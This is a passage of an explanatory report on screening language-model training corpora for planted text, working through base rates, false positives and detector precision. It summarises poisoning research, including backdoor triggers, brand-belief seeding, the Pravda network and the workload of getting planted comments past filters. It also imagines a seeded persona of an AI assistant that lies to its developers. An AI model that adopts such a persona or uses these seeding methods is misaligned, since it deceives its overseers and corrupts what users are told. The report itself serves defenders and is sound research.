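# False Positives and Base Rates in Screening Training Corpora for Seeded Text

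## What does screening a training corpus involve?

Screening a training corpus means running a detector over a language model's training text to find documents that someone planted to influence the model. A detector that wrongly flags one legitimate document in a thousand will flag about 12 million legitimate documents in a corpus of 12 billion. If the corpus holds a few hundred planted documents, or even a hundred thousand, almost all the documents the detector flags are legitimate.

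Developers build a language model mainly through pretraining. They feed it a very large body of text, called the corpus, and adjust it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The corpus is made up of documents, each usually the text of a single web page. Most of these pages come from web crawls, in which a program follows links from site to site and saves what it finds. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) describes the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, as the standard raw material of open pretraining corpora. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl alone contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all fetched within two weeks (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

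### From web page to training text

Whether a model trains on a given web page depends on a chain of filters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such chain in enough detail to follow. The team built Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models, and started its web portion from 104 Common Crawl archives covering mid-2013 to the end of 2024.

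The first step is text extraction. A program strips out the page's code and menus and keeps the running text. For the Citroën post, that means the article and usually the comments, depending on the program's settings. *RefinedGAW* (2026), for example, extracted its German academic corpus with readers' comments switched off. Extraction can also discard many pages. In that project, failed extractions and a minimum length of 300 characters removed 58% of 1.88 billion captured pages. Dolma 3's published counts start after extraction, at 252.6 billion documents.

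The next step is to apply simple rules. Limits on length removed 40% of Dolma 3's documents, rules against too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and rules against internal repetition removed 12.5%. A blocklist of web addresses removed less than 1%. Other rules delete stock phrases such as "items in cart" and drop the document if little text remains.

A small classifier identifies each document's language, and Dolma 3 keeps a document if the classifier gives at least a 65% probability that it is English. This step removed only 2.4% of the documents, which looks low for a crawl of the whole web, probably because of the order of the filters. Ettinger and colleagues ran the slow language filter late, and a page that would fail two filters counts as removed by whichever runs first. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that only 24.3% of raw crawl pages pass language identification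 in the pipeline of DCLM, an earlier open corpus. Of the pages that pass, 33.2% survive the filters of FineWeb and 46.8% survive those of C4, two other open corpora, so the losses vary a good deal with the choice of filters.

The next step is deduplication, because crawlers revisit pages for years and the archive may hold dozens of copies of the Citroën post. Dolma 3's developers first removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. They then grouped documents that shared roughly 80% of their short token sequences and kept the most recently crawled version from each group. As a side effect, if someone added a comment to the Citroën post last month, the version with the new comment stays. Finally, they deleted long passages that recurred across the remaining documents.

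Finally, a quality classifier scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text. For Dolma 3, the good examples included plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones came from an ordinary sample of the web. Within each topic, the developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best documents up to seven times. A planted document with a high score could therefore appear seven times in the training data.

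| Stage of Dolma 3's web data | Documents left (billions) | Share of extracted documents |
|---|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rules and language identification | 38.7 | 15.3% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 | 1.2% |

The ordinary filters discard nearly 99% of the extracted documents, for reasons unrelated to manipulation. They remove some planted text along the way, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that the filters were not designed to catch it. A quality score is a poor way to detect manipulation. Some website owners run a program called Iocaine, which feeds machine-made junk to AI crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports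 that DCLM's quality classifier scores 89.7% of that junk above its threshold for keeping a document. The junk is kept out only because earlier filters remove it.

### What seeded text looks like

Seeded text is text that someone puts on the web so that models later trained on it will absorb a belief, a persona or a hidden behaviour.

To plant a belief, Graf and colleagues wrote short passages that favour one brand over its rival. In the plainest version, somebody asks whether Citroën or Renault makes the more comfortable cars, and a three-sentence reply praises Citroën's suspension and seats. A car enthusiast could have posted the same text as a blog comment. The researchers then trained small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on corpora in which such passages supplied 0.1% of the tokens. The models' preference for the favoured brand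 rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, with little difference between passages that carried chat-style labels and those in bare prose. After further training on clean conversations, the effect of the bare prose almost disappeared in the two largest models. The experiment is good evidence that unremarkable prose can shift a model during pretraining, but much weaker evidence that the shift reaches users of the finished product.

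To plant a persona, someone might publish several thousand stories and forum posts about an AI assistant with a particular name that charms users and quietly lies to its developers. They would hope that a future model, when addressed by that name, adopts the persona. But the web is full of sincere fiction about deceitful machines, and a story written for readers could be word for word identical to one written to influence training. Text counts as seeded because of the purpose of the person who placed it, and that purpose may not be evident from the text. A detector that judges each document on its own can therefore confuse the two, however well it reads them.

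To plant a hidden trigger, an attacker writes documents that pair a chosen phrase with an abnormal continuation. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears in a user's request. Graf and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a model answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases appear, so that users can't get useful replies on those topics. Such text tends to look stranger than a car review. It is also less likely to survive if developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some do. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed the nonsense strings but left about two thirds of the planted brand claims intact.

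An attacker has good reason to prefer seeded text that looks ordinary. Several open projects publish their filters, so anyone can run a draft through them and revise it until it passes.

### Where a detector could sit

A developer could add a seeding detector at almost any point in the chain. An earlier detector has more information about each page but more pages to check. During extraction, the software still has the page's code and can tell the blogger's own words from strangers' comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing the comments or filtering them separately at that stage, because after extraction the article and comments are one run of text with no boundary between them. But a detector that runs during extraction has to process every page in the crawl.

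Dolma 3 was down to 38.7 billion documents just before deduplication, which left a quarter as many. Near-identical praise for a car on four hundred unrelated sites is a clue to seeding, but a detector can't find that clue in a single copy. Screening after deduplication therefore gives the detector less to read but loses this evidence, unless the copies were recorded first. *RefinedGAW* keeps the addresses, dates and number of captures for every unique text.

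Existing pipelines can accommodate another classifier. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a web pipeline with a dedicated classifier for sensitive content alongside its quality rules. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied their filter last, to DCLM text that had already been curated, to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. A list of 6,178 technical terms flagged suspicious documents using little compute, and in one version of the pipeline a trained classifier then ran only on those. The worked example below follows them in placing the detector last, on text that has passed every other filter.

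### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100,500 documents, having planted 500 of them.

| | Seeded | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 450 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 | 99,900 |

Four measures describe this table:

- **Recall** is the share of seeded documents that the detector flags: 450 of 500, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of legitimate documents that it flags: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
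- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are in fact seeded: 450 of 550, or about 82%.
- **The base rate** is the share of all documents that are seeded, before any screening: 500 of 100,500, or about 0.5%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so neither changes if the developer adds another million legitimate documents of the same kind. Precision uses both columns, so it falls as the number of legitimate documents grows (Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation). A precision of 82% on this test therefore does not predict the precision on a real corpus, where the developer did not choose how many seeded documents to include.

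The false-positive rate is more stable, but it still depends on which harmless documents are screened. O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of terms on 10,809 documents that contained the knowledge they wanted to remove and 19,521 that did not. Recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%, which means the list flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents. On the actual pretraining corpus, the same list flagged only 8.4% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much more than 8%. The rate was higher in the test because many of the harmless documents there were general biology papers, or web pages that had been included because the list flagged them.

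A seeding detector's false positive rate, if measured on deliberately difficult examples, will overstate how much honest text it would wrongly flag across a whole corpus. Measuring on random web pages will understate the problem for the subjects that seeders care about, because honest writing on those subjects most resembles planted text. For example, the detector would wrongly flag genuine comparisons of Citroën and Renault far more often than recipes.

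### The example corpus

The later calculations use an imaginary corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 12 billion documents, an average of 1,250 tokens each. The total is realistic for a current model, since the Olmo 3 models trained on about 6 trillion tokens and the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* trained on 20.7 trillion.

The document length comes from the DCLM text used by O'Brien and colleagues, which contained roughly 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents, or about 1,220 tokens per document. The average varies between corpora, and in Dolma 3's pool of cleaned web pages it is about 840 tokens. At that length, 15 trillion tokens would fill nearly 18 billion documents, and a detector with the same false-positive rate would flag nearly 18 million legitimate ones instead of 12 million. The figure of 12 million is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, which is precise enough for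 this purpose.

The example detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, as in the table above. Both figures are assumptions, chosen because they are round numbers. The false-positive rate is an average over the whole corpus, which includes texts as different as recipes and car reviews.

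## How rare is seeded text in a training corpus?

The worked example still needs a base rate, and nobody has measured one for a real training corpus. Counting seeded documents requires recognising them, and the text alone is often not enough for that. Investigators have exposed some campaigns, but a count based on those would miss any that stayed hidden. A defender can still estimate a plausible range from experiments on how little planted text is enough to change a model and from counts of the text published in known campaigns.

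### The lower end: 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. They used models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They usually used about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models got more, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

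The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If an attacker needs a fixed number *n* of planted documents in a corpus of *N*, the base rate is *n*/*N*, which falls as the corpus grows. The table assumes 1,250 tokens per document.

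| Corpus | Tokens | Documents | Base rate with 250 seeded documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 9.6 million | 26 in a million |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 208 million | 1.2 in a million |
| Example corpus | 15 trillion | 12 billion | 0.02 in a million |

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of those in the largest model's. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the example corpus is 58 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained on. If the pattern holds at that size, doubling the corpus halves the base rate without changing the number of documents an attacker needs.

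Such a trigger is less certain to reach users. After pretraining, developers turn a model into a usable chatbot through post-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish models after this step. In an appendix, they tested a different trigger, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. A short round of further training brought its success rate close to zero, and they conclude that their pretraining attacks do not persist. But that further training consisted of German questions with English answers, so it taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

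However, in the earlier paper *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied two standard kinds of post-training. Their gibberish trigger survived when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens. That is 1 million tokens, about two and a half times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. A trigger that survives post-training could therefore need a few times more than 250 documents, but there is no good reason yet to think it needs thousands of times more.

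### Getting planted text past the filters

In both of these experiments, the researchers put their text straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web has to get it through extraction and filtering first. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of success for planted blog comments with a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

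For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed Dolma 3's simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

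The 0.13% that an attacker could control is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the finished corpus. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is a finished corpus, so the two percentages have different denominators. Dolma 3's counts allow a rough correction. Its filters kept about 15% of ordinary pages and then 60% of those, or roughly 9% overall, leaving deduplication aside. Dividing 0.13% by 9% gives about 1.5% of the surviving pages.

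Nobody could get near that ceiling, because reaching it would require a successful comment on every page that shows comments. Fewer than a quarter of those pages accept posts without an account, and a saved page does not show what spam protection the site runs.

The estimate is more useful for working out an attacker's workload. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Only 3.4% of those have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times, which is a small job for automated software. However, the 250 documents in the trigger experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, and a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would be enough.

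### How much text it takes to shift a belief

In the brand experiments described earlier, planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Graf and colleagues also ran them at 0.01% and 0.001%, with the passages laid out as chats between a user and an assistant. They compared how often each model preferred the promoted brand with how often a clean model of the same size did. The table gives the difference in percentage points for the smallest and largest models, before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests. The number of planted tokens is the rate times the training length, which is about 40 tokens per parameter.

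| Model | Share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

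At the same rate of 0.001%, the large model moved almost four times as far as the small one. The results are more consistent when compared by number of planted tokens. The small model moved 9.5 points with 260,000 tokens, and the large one moved 11.2 with 520,000. The three model sizes in between roughly fit the same curve, which levels off at around 20 points. So beliefs may also depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share. The experiment was not designed to separate the two, and model size varied along with the other factors. But if the pattern held in the example corpus, a shift like the large model's would take only about 400 documents, which would hold 520,000 tokens.

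Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the large model. With 20 test questions per pair of brands, the remaining two or three points could be noise. Zhang and colleagues found a more durable effect. They planted false comparisons (that California is larger than Texas, for example) and product preferences at 0.1% of tokens, and the bias was still measurable after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has settled whether planted beliefs would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial model.

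### What real campaigns have published

The best-documented real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes it as almost certainly an attempt to shape language models' answers. That is an inference from the network's behaviour, mainly its enormous output and small human readership.

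Estimates of the Pravda network's output are all in the millions of articles. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, put it at 3.6 million or more a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) puts the total at more than 6 million. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) describes a collection of more than 15 million articles from 88 websites in 47 languages. The collection has doubled from 7 million, which reflects both how much the network wrote and how much CheckFirst gathered.

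Far fewer of these articles reach Common Crawl. DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If filtering removed none of them, they would make up about 3 in every million documents in the example corpus. Filtering would probably remove many, since the network copies its material and deduplication targets copies. But the count leaves out the network's pages in other languages.

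A second count shows how hard it is to measure the rate of seeded text. In a personal blog post, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 306 web domains linked to the network against 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone. He also found 2 matching documents per million in the low-quality part of Nemotron, a curated training dataset from NVIDIA, and 30 per million in the high-quality part.

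These numbers are probably much too high. Two thirds of the Common Crawl matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-established newspapers called Pravda. There were also 880,000 matches for 2020, years before the English and German sites began publishing. Genuine newspapers score well on quality, which would explain the higher rate in Nemotron's high-quality part more simply than Brandizzi's suggestion that quality filters struggle with subtle propaganda. He estimates that only 2.68% of the Common Crawl matches were hardcore propaganda. If the same share applied to the matches in Nemotron's high-quality part, less than 1 document in a million there would be hardcore propaganda.

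Counting by domain can also miss relevant documents. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. Many of those documents will have sincere authors, so not all of them are seeded text. Some developers already remove the known sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training pipeline that filters out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. For such a developer, the relevant base rate is the rate of text from campaigns nobody has listed.

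Plans for other campaigns are of a similar size. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. The documents describe a project to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Many of the planned pages may never have existed.

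There is good reason to doubt how much this has achieved. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33% of their responses. The German broadcaster NDR tested something narrower, whether chatbots cited the network as a source, and found that they did in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Neither test is strong evidence about training data, because a chatbot can find these articles through a live web search.

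DFRLab tried to test directly whether a model had trained on particular articles. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. Perhaps Meta's filters removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, so the test can't rule out a subtler influence. The test was also uninformative about the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ends.

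Commercial web spam is far more common than any of these campaigns. Some past studies put it at a double-digit percentage of web pages. Even at 10%, spam would be ten thousand times as common as seeded text at 1 document in 100,000, so the success of spam filters is a poor guide to how well a seeding detector would do. But the two categories can overlap. A company that fills comment sections with praise for its cars to influence chatbots is seeding text, and if spammers did this on a large scale, the base rate could rise well above the rate in any known campaign.

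### Three levels for the worked example

The later calculations use three seeding levels, which cover most of this range.

| Seeded documents | Base rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 2 in 100 million | The number that installed a trigger at every model size tested |
| 120,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The lowest share of tokens that shifted brand preferences, and the share at which a gibberish trigger survived post-training |
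| 12 million | 1 in 1,000 | The highest share of tokens in the belief experiments |

The middle level is closest to what is known about real campaigns. It is about three times the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, and a little over half the number of pages in the German plan. An attacker who relied on blog comments would have to post about 3 million to reach it.

The top level is close to a worst case. It would require either roughly the entire collection of Pravda articles surviving every filter or about 300 million comments, four times the number of pages with comments in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone. Earlier research had found that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its periodic snapshots, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they considered,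 which gives about 0.27%. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them.

The middle and top levels convert shares of tokens into shares of documents, assuming that a seeded document is of average length and seeded from beginning to end. If the planted text is instead a 50-token comment under someone else's article, the same number of tokens is spread across 25 times as many documents. A share of 0.001% of tokens would then mean 3 million affected pages, or 1 in 4,000, though nearly all the text on each page would be legitimate.

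All three levels are also averages over the whole corpus, and a campaign can make seeded text much more common in a smaller language. Suppose 1% of the example corpus, or 120 million documents, is in one such language. If a tenth of the middle level's seeded documents were in that language, the base rate there would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the average.

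## Why does an accurate detector flag mostly legitimate text?

At the middle seeding level, the example detector catches 108,000 of the 120,000 seeded documents but flags about 12 million legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents are therefore seeded, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all documents correctly.

Overall accuracy, the share of all documents that a detector judges correctly, is misleading here. A program that flags nothing would be useless, but it would be 99.999% accurate because it would be wrong only about the 120,000 seeded documents. It would make a hundredth as many mistakes as the example detector.

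The confusion usually comes from mistaking the error rate among legitimate documents for the error rate among flagged ones. If 99.9% of legitimate documents pass, it doesn't follow that a document that fails is 99.9% certain to be seeded. Calculating that probability also requires the base rate.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' theorem makes the connection. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, and pick a document at random. The chance that it is both seeded and flagged is *b* × *r*. The chance that it is legitimate and flagged anyway is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Every flagged document is one or the other, so the seeded share of them is:

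precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

At the middle level, *b* × *r* is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 in a million. The other term is 0.99999 × 0.001, or about 1,000 in a million. Precision is 9 / 1,009, which is 0.9%.

The same relation is easier to use as odds, meaning the ratio of seeded documents to legitimate ones. Before any screening the odds are *b* to (1 − *b*). Among flagged documents they are *b* × *r* to (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing one by the other leaves only *r* / *f*, so:

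odds after a flag = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate)

The factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the example detector it is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, however rare seeded text is. This makes it a better summary of a detector than precision, which also depends on the corpus. A flag from this detector is strong evidence. At the middle level, it raises the odds that a text is seeded from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 111, but the flagged text is still probably legitimate because seeded text is so rare.

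| | 250 seeded | 120,000 seeded | 12 million seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds before a flag | 1 to 48 million | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 999 |
| Seeded documents flagged | 225 | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| Legitimate documents flagged | 12 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Odds after a flag | 1 to 53,000 | 1 to 111 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Precision | 0.002% | 0.9% | 47% |
| Seeded documents missed | 25 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
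| False-positive rate needed for 50% precision | 2 in 100 million | 9 in a million | 9 in 10,000 |

The number of wrongly flagged documents stays near 12 million in all three columns, because nearly the whole corpus is legitimate in each. At 1,250 tokens per document, that is 15 billion tokens.

The last row is calculated by setting the number of correct flags equal to the number of wrong ones. At the lowest level, the detector finds 225 seeded documents, so it could wrongly flag only 225 of the other 12 billion if half its flags were to be right. That is a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100 million, about 53,000 times lower than the example detector's. At the middle level, the rate would have to be 9 in a million, or 111 times lower. Even at the top level, slightly more than half of the example detector's flags are wrong.

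The odds form also makes other cases quick to check. In the smaller language described earlier, where the base rate was 1 in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 900 gives a precision of about 8%. That assumes the detector makes no more mistakes in that language than elsewhere, which is optimistic if its developers built it mostly on English.

### Why better recall barely helps

Suppose the developer improves the example detector at the middle level, changing one error rate at a time.

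| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 90% |

Improving recall from 70% to 100% would be a major achievement, but it would raise precision only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of a thousand would raise precision from under 1% to 90%.

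Doubling recall and halving the false-positive rate have exactly the same effect on the odds that a flagged document is seeded, but the false-positive rate has more room to improve. Recall can't go above 100%, so a detector that already catches 70% of seeded documents can improve those odds by at most a factor of about 1.4 through better recall. The false-positive rate can keep falling by factors of ten as long as people find ways to lower it.

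In practice the two rates are linked, because most detectors score each document and flag those that score above a threshold the developer picks. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. If a stricter setting of the example detector had 9% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, its likelihood ratio would be 9,000, ten times higher than before, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 8%. But it would find only 10,800 of the 120,000 seeded documents. Someone who judged detectors by precision alone would prefer this setting, even though it would leave the other 109,200 in the corpus.

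### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

This problem arose in computer security well before anyone trained a large language model. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the arithmetic to software that scans a computer system's activity log and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. He argued, against the common view at the time, that false alarms set the limit on how useful such software can be.

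Axelsson began with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because a positive result multiplies the initial odds of illness, 1 to 9,999, by 99, giving about 1 to 101.

He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It writes about 1 million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records (an estimate from an earlier study of real intrusion logs). So 20 records in a million contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

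If the software has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 100,000. The odds before an alarm are about 1 to 50,000, so the odds after it are 2 to 1, and about two thirds of alarms are real. (The paper's "0.66%" is a slip for 0.66, since the same sentence explains it as about two thirds of all alarms.) With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share of real alarms falls to 58%, still a modest change for a large loss of recall.

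With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if recall is perfect. Axelsson also showed this without the formula. If ten records make up one event, the installation produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces 100 false alarms a day. He thought a security officer facing that many false alarms would stop paying attention.

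He doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. To do so, a designer would have to leave out every rule that had even a remote chance of firing on innocent activity, including activity nobody had yet thought of. He had not measured this, and he said that his base rate was also a subjective estimate. The arithmetic holds whatever the true values are, but his doubt about detectors was a judgement about the technology of 1999.

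The example corpus at the middle level is close to Axelsson's case. Its base rate is half of his, and its detector has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and slightly lower recall, so its precision is a little under half of his 2%. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records and intrusions would not increase at the same pace. The same may be happening with training corpora. If an attacker needs no more documents for a larger corpus, as the results of Souly and colleagues suggest, then doubling the corpus doubles the false positives and leaves the number of seeded documents unchanged.

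Axelsson also considered how far to trust the software when it raises no alarm. It can be trusted almost completely, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a random record was already 99.998% certain to be innocent before the software read it. It is more useful to compare the proportion of seeded documents before and after screening. At the middle level, 12,000 seeded documents remain among nearly 12 billion unflagged ones, or 1 in a million, down from 1 in 100,000. Deleting every flagged document therefore cuts the proportion tenfold.

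An intrusion alarm is useful only if a person responds to it, so his officer has to deal with every false one. Corpus screening differs in this important respect, because a developer can delete 12 million documents without anyone reading them.

### What published detectors achieve

The example detector's likelihood ratio of 900 is an assumption that can be compared with test results from real detectors. Papers on these detectors usually call the planted examples poison. Most of the tests use far more poison than any of the three seeding levels, which makes the detectors' precision look high. Converting each result to a likelihood ratio removes this effect.

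*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results for images. The method assumes that an expert has already checked a handful of training images and confirmed two as poisoned, and that two clean images are available from each of ten classes, such as ships or frogs. A neural network places similar images near each other, and the method compares every unchecked image with those 22. It removes the image if the two poisoned ones account for at least half of the similarity-weighted total.

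The paper tests this method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, with 500 of them poisoned. Across nine test settings, the method caught between 480 and 500 of the poisoned images on average and removed between 272 and 506 clean ones. The paper reports this as 35.4–50.8% false positives, meaning the share of removed images that were clean. The false-positive rate as this report defines it, the share of clean images removed, is only 0.55% to 1.0%. Both figures are correct, but anyone who confuses them will be off by a factor of fifty or more.

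About half to two thirds of the removed images were poisoned, a much higher precision than the example detector's 0.9%, because 1% of the images in the test were poisoned. The likelihood ratio was between 96 and 181, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 the same method would have a precision of 0.1% to 0.2%. With the same error rates, it would wrongly flag between 66 million and 123 million documents in the example corpus.

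In a second set, Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images, the method found only 126 of the 250 poisoned images but removed just 61 clean ones. That is a false-positive rate of 0.06% and a likelihood ratio of about 820, close to the example detector's. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 0.8%, at least four times as high as for the first set, although the method caught only half as large a share of the poisoned images.

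These results apply only loosely to text. The attacker in these tests altered the pixels of each poisoned image, which left a trace to find, while seeded text can be word for word what a sincere author would write. The two confirmed examples also come from the same attack as the rest of the poison, whereas a web corpus may contain several unrelated campaigns, most of them unknown. The low false-positive rate also depends on having clean examples from every class, and nobody has a complete list of the classes of web page. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random rather than from every class, the number of clean images removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

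Screening is harder without confirmed examples. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs none, for images paired with text. It ranks every pair on six measures, such as how often the pair's phrases recur elsewhere and whether the most similar images have similar captions. It then looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, refines that group, and automatically sets how much to remove. Over 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The likelihood ratio of those averages is 18, which gives a precision of about 0.02% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. On the example corpus, a false-positive rate of 5.4% would flag about 650 million legitimate documents.

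Results varied widely around the averages, since the method removed no clean examples in three of the set-ups and 16% of them in another. The test on data with no poison is probably the most relevant one for a corpus with very little seeding. The method always removes something, and in this test it removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixture of four sources. CC3M, a web-derived source, lost the largest share in the mixture, 41% of its examples, compared with 5% when the method ran on it alone. The mixture result may be the better guide to a web corpus, which combines millions of sources.

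Rarity can also hurt recall. Li and colleagues varied the share of poison for one attack, and at every share they tried between zero and 5%, the method missed all the poison while still removing 10% of the corpus. Yet in their main comparison, the method caught every example of the same attack at a share that works out to about 0.3%. So rarity alone can't explain the failure, which probably also depends on which clean examples surround the poison.

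### Detectors that read text

The text results are weaker. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 planted records to 5,040 ordinary maths exercises like those companies collect from users to train a model further. Each planted record asks for a question on some topic and answers with a maths question. Nothing in it is false or harmful. The attacker wants the trained model to repeat questions that other people contributed.

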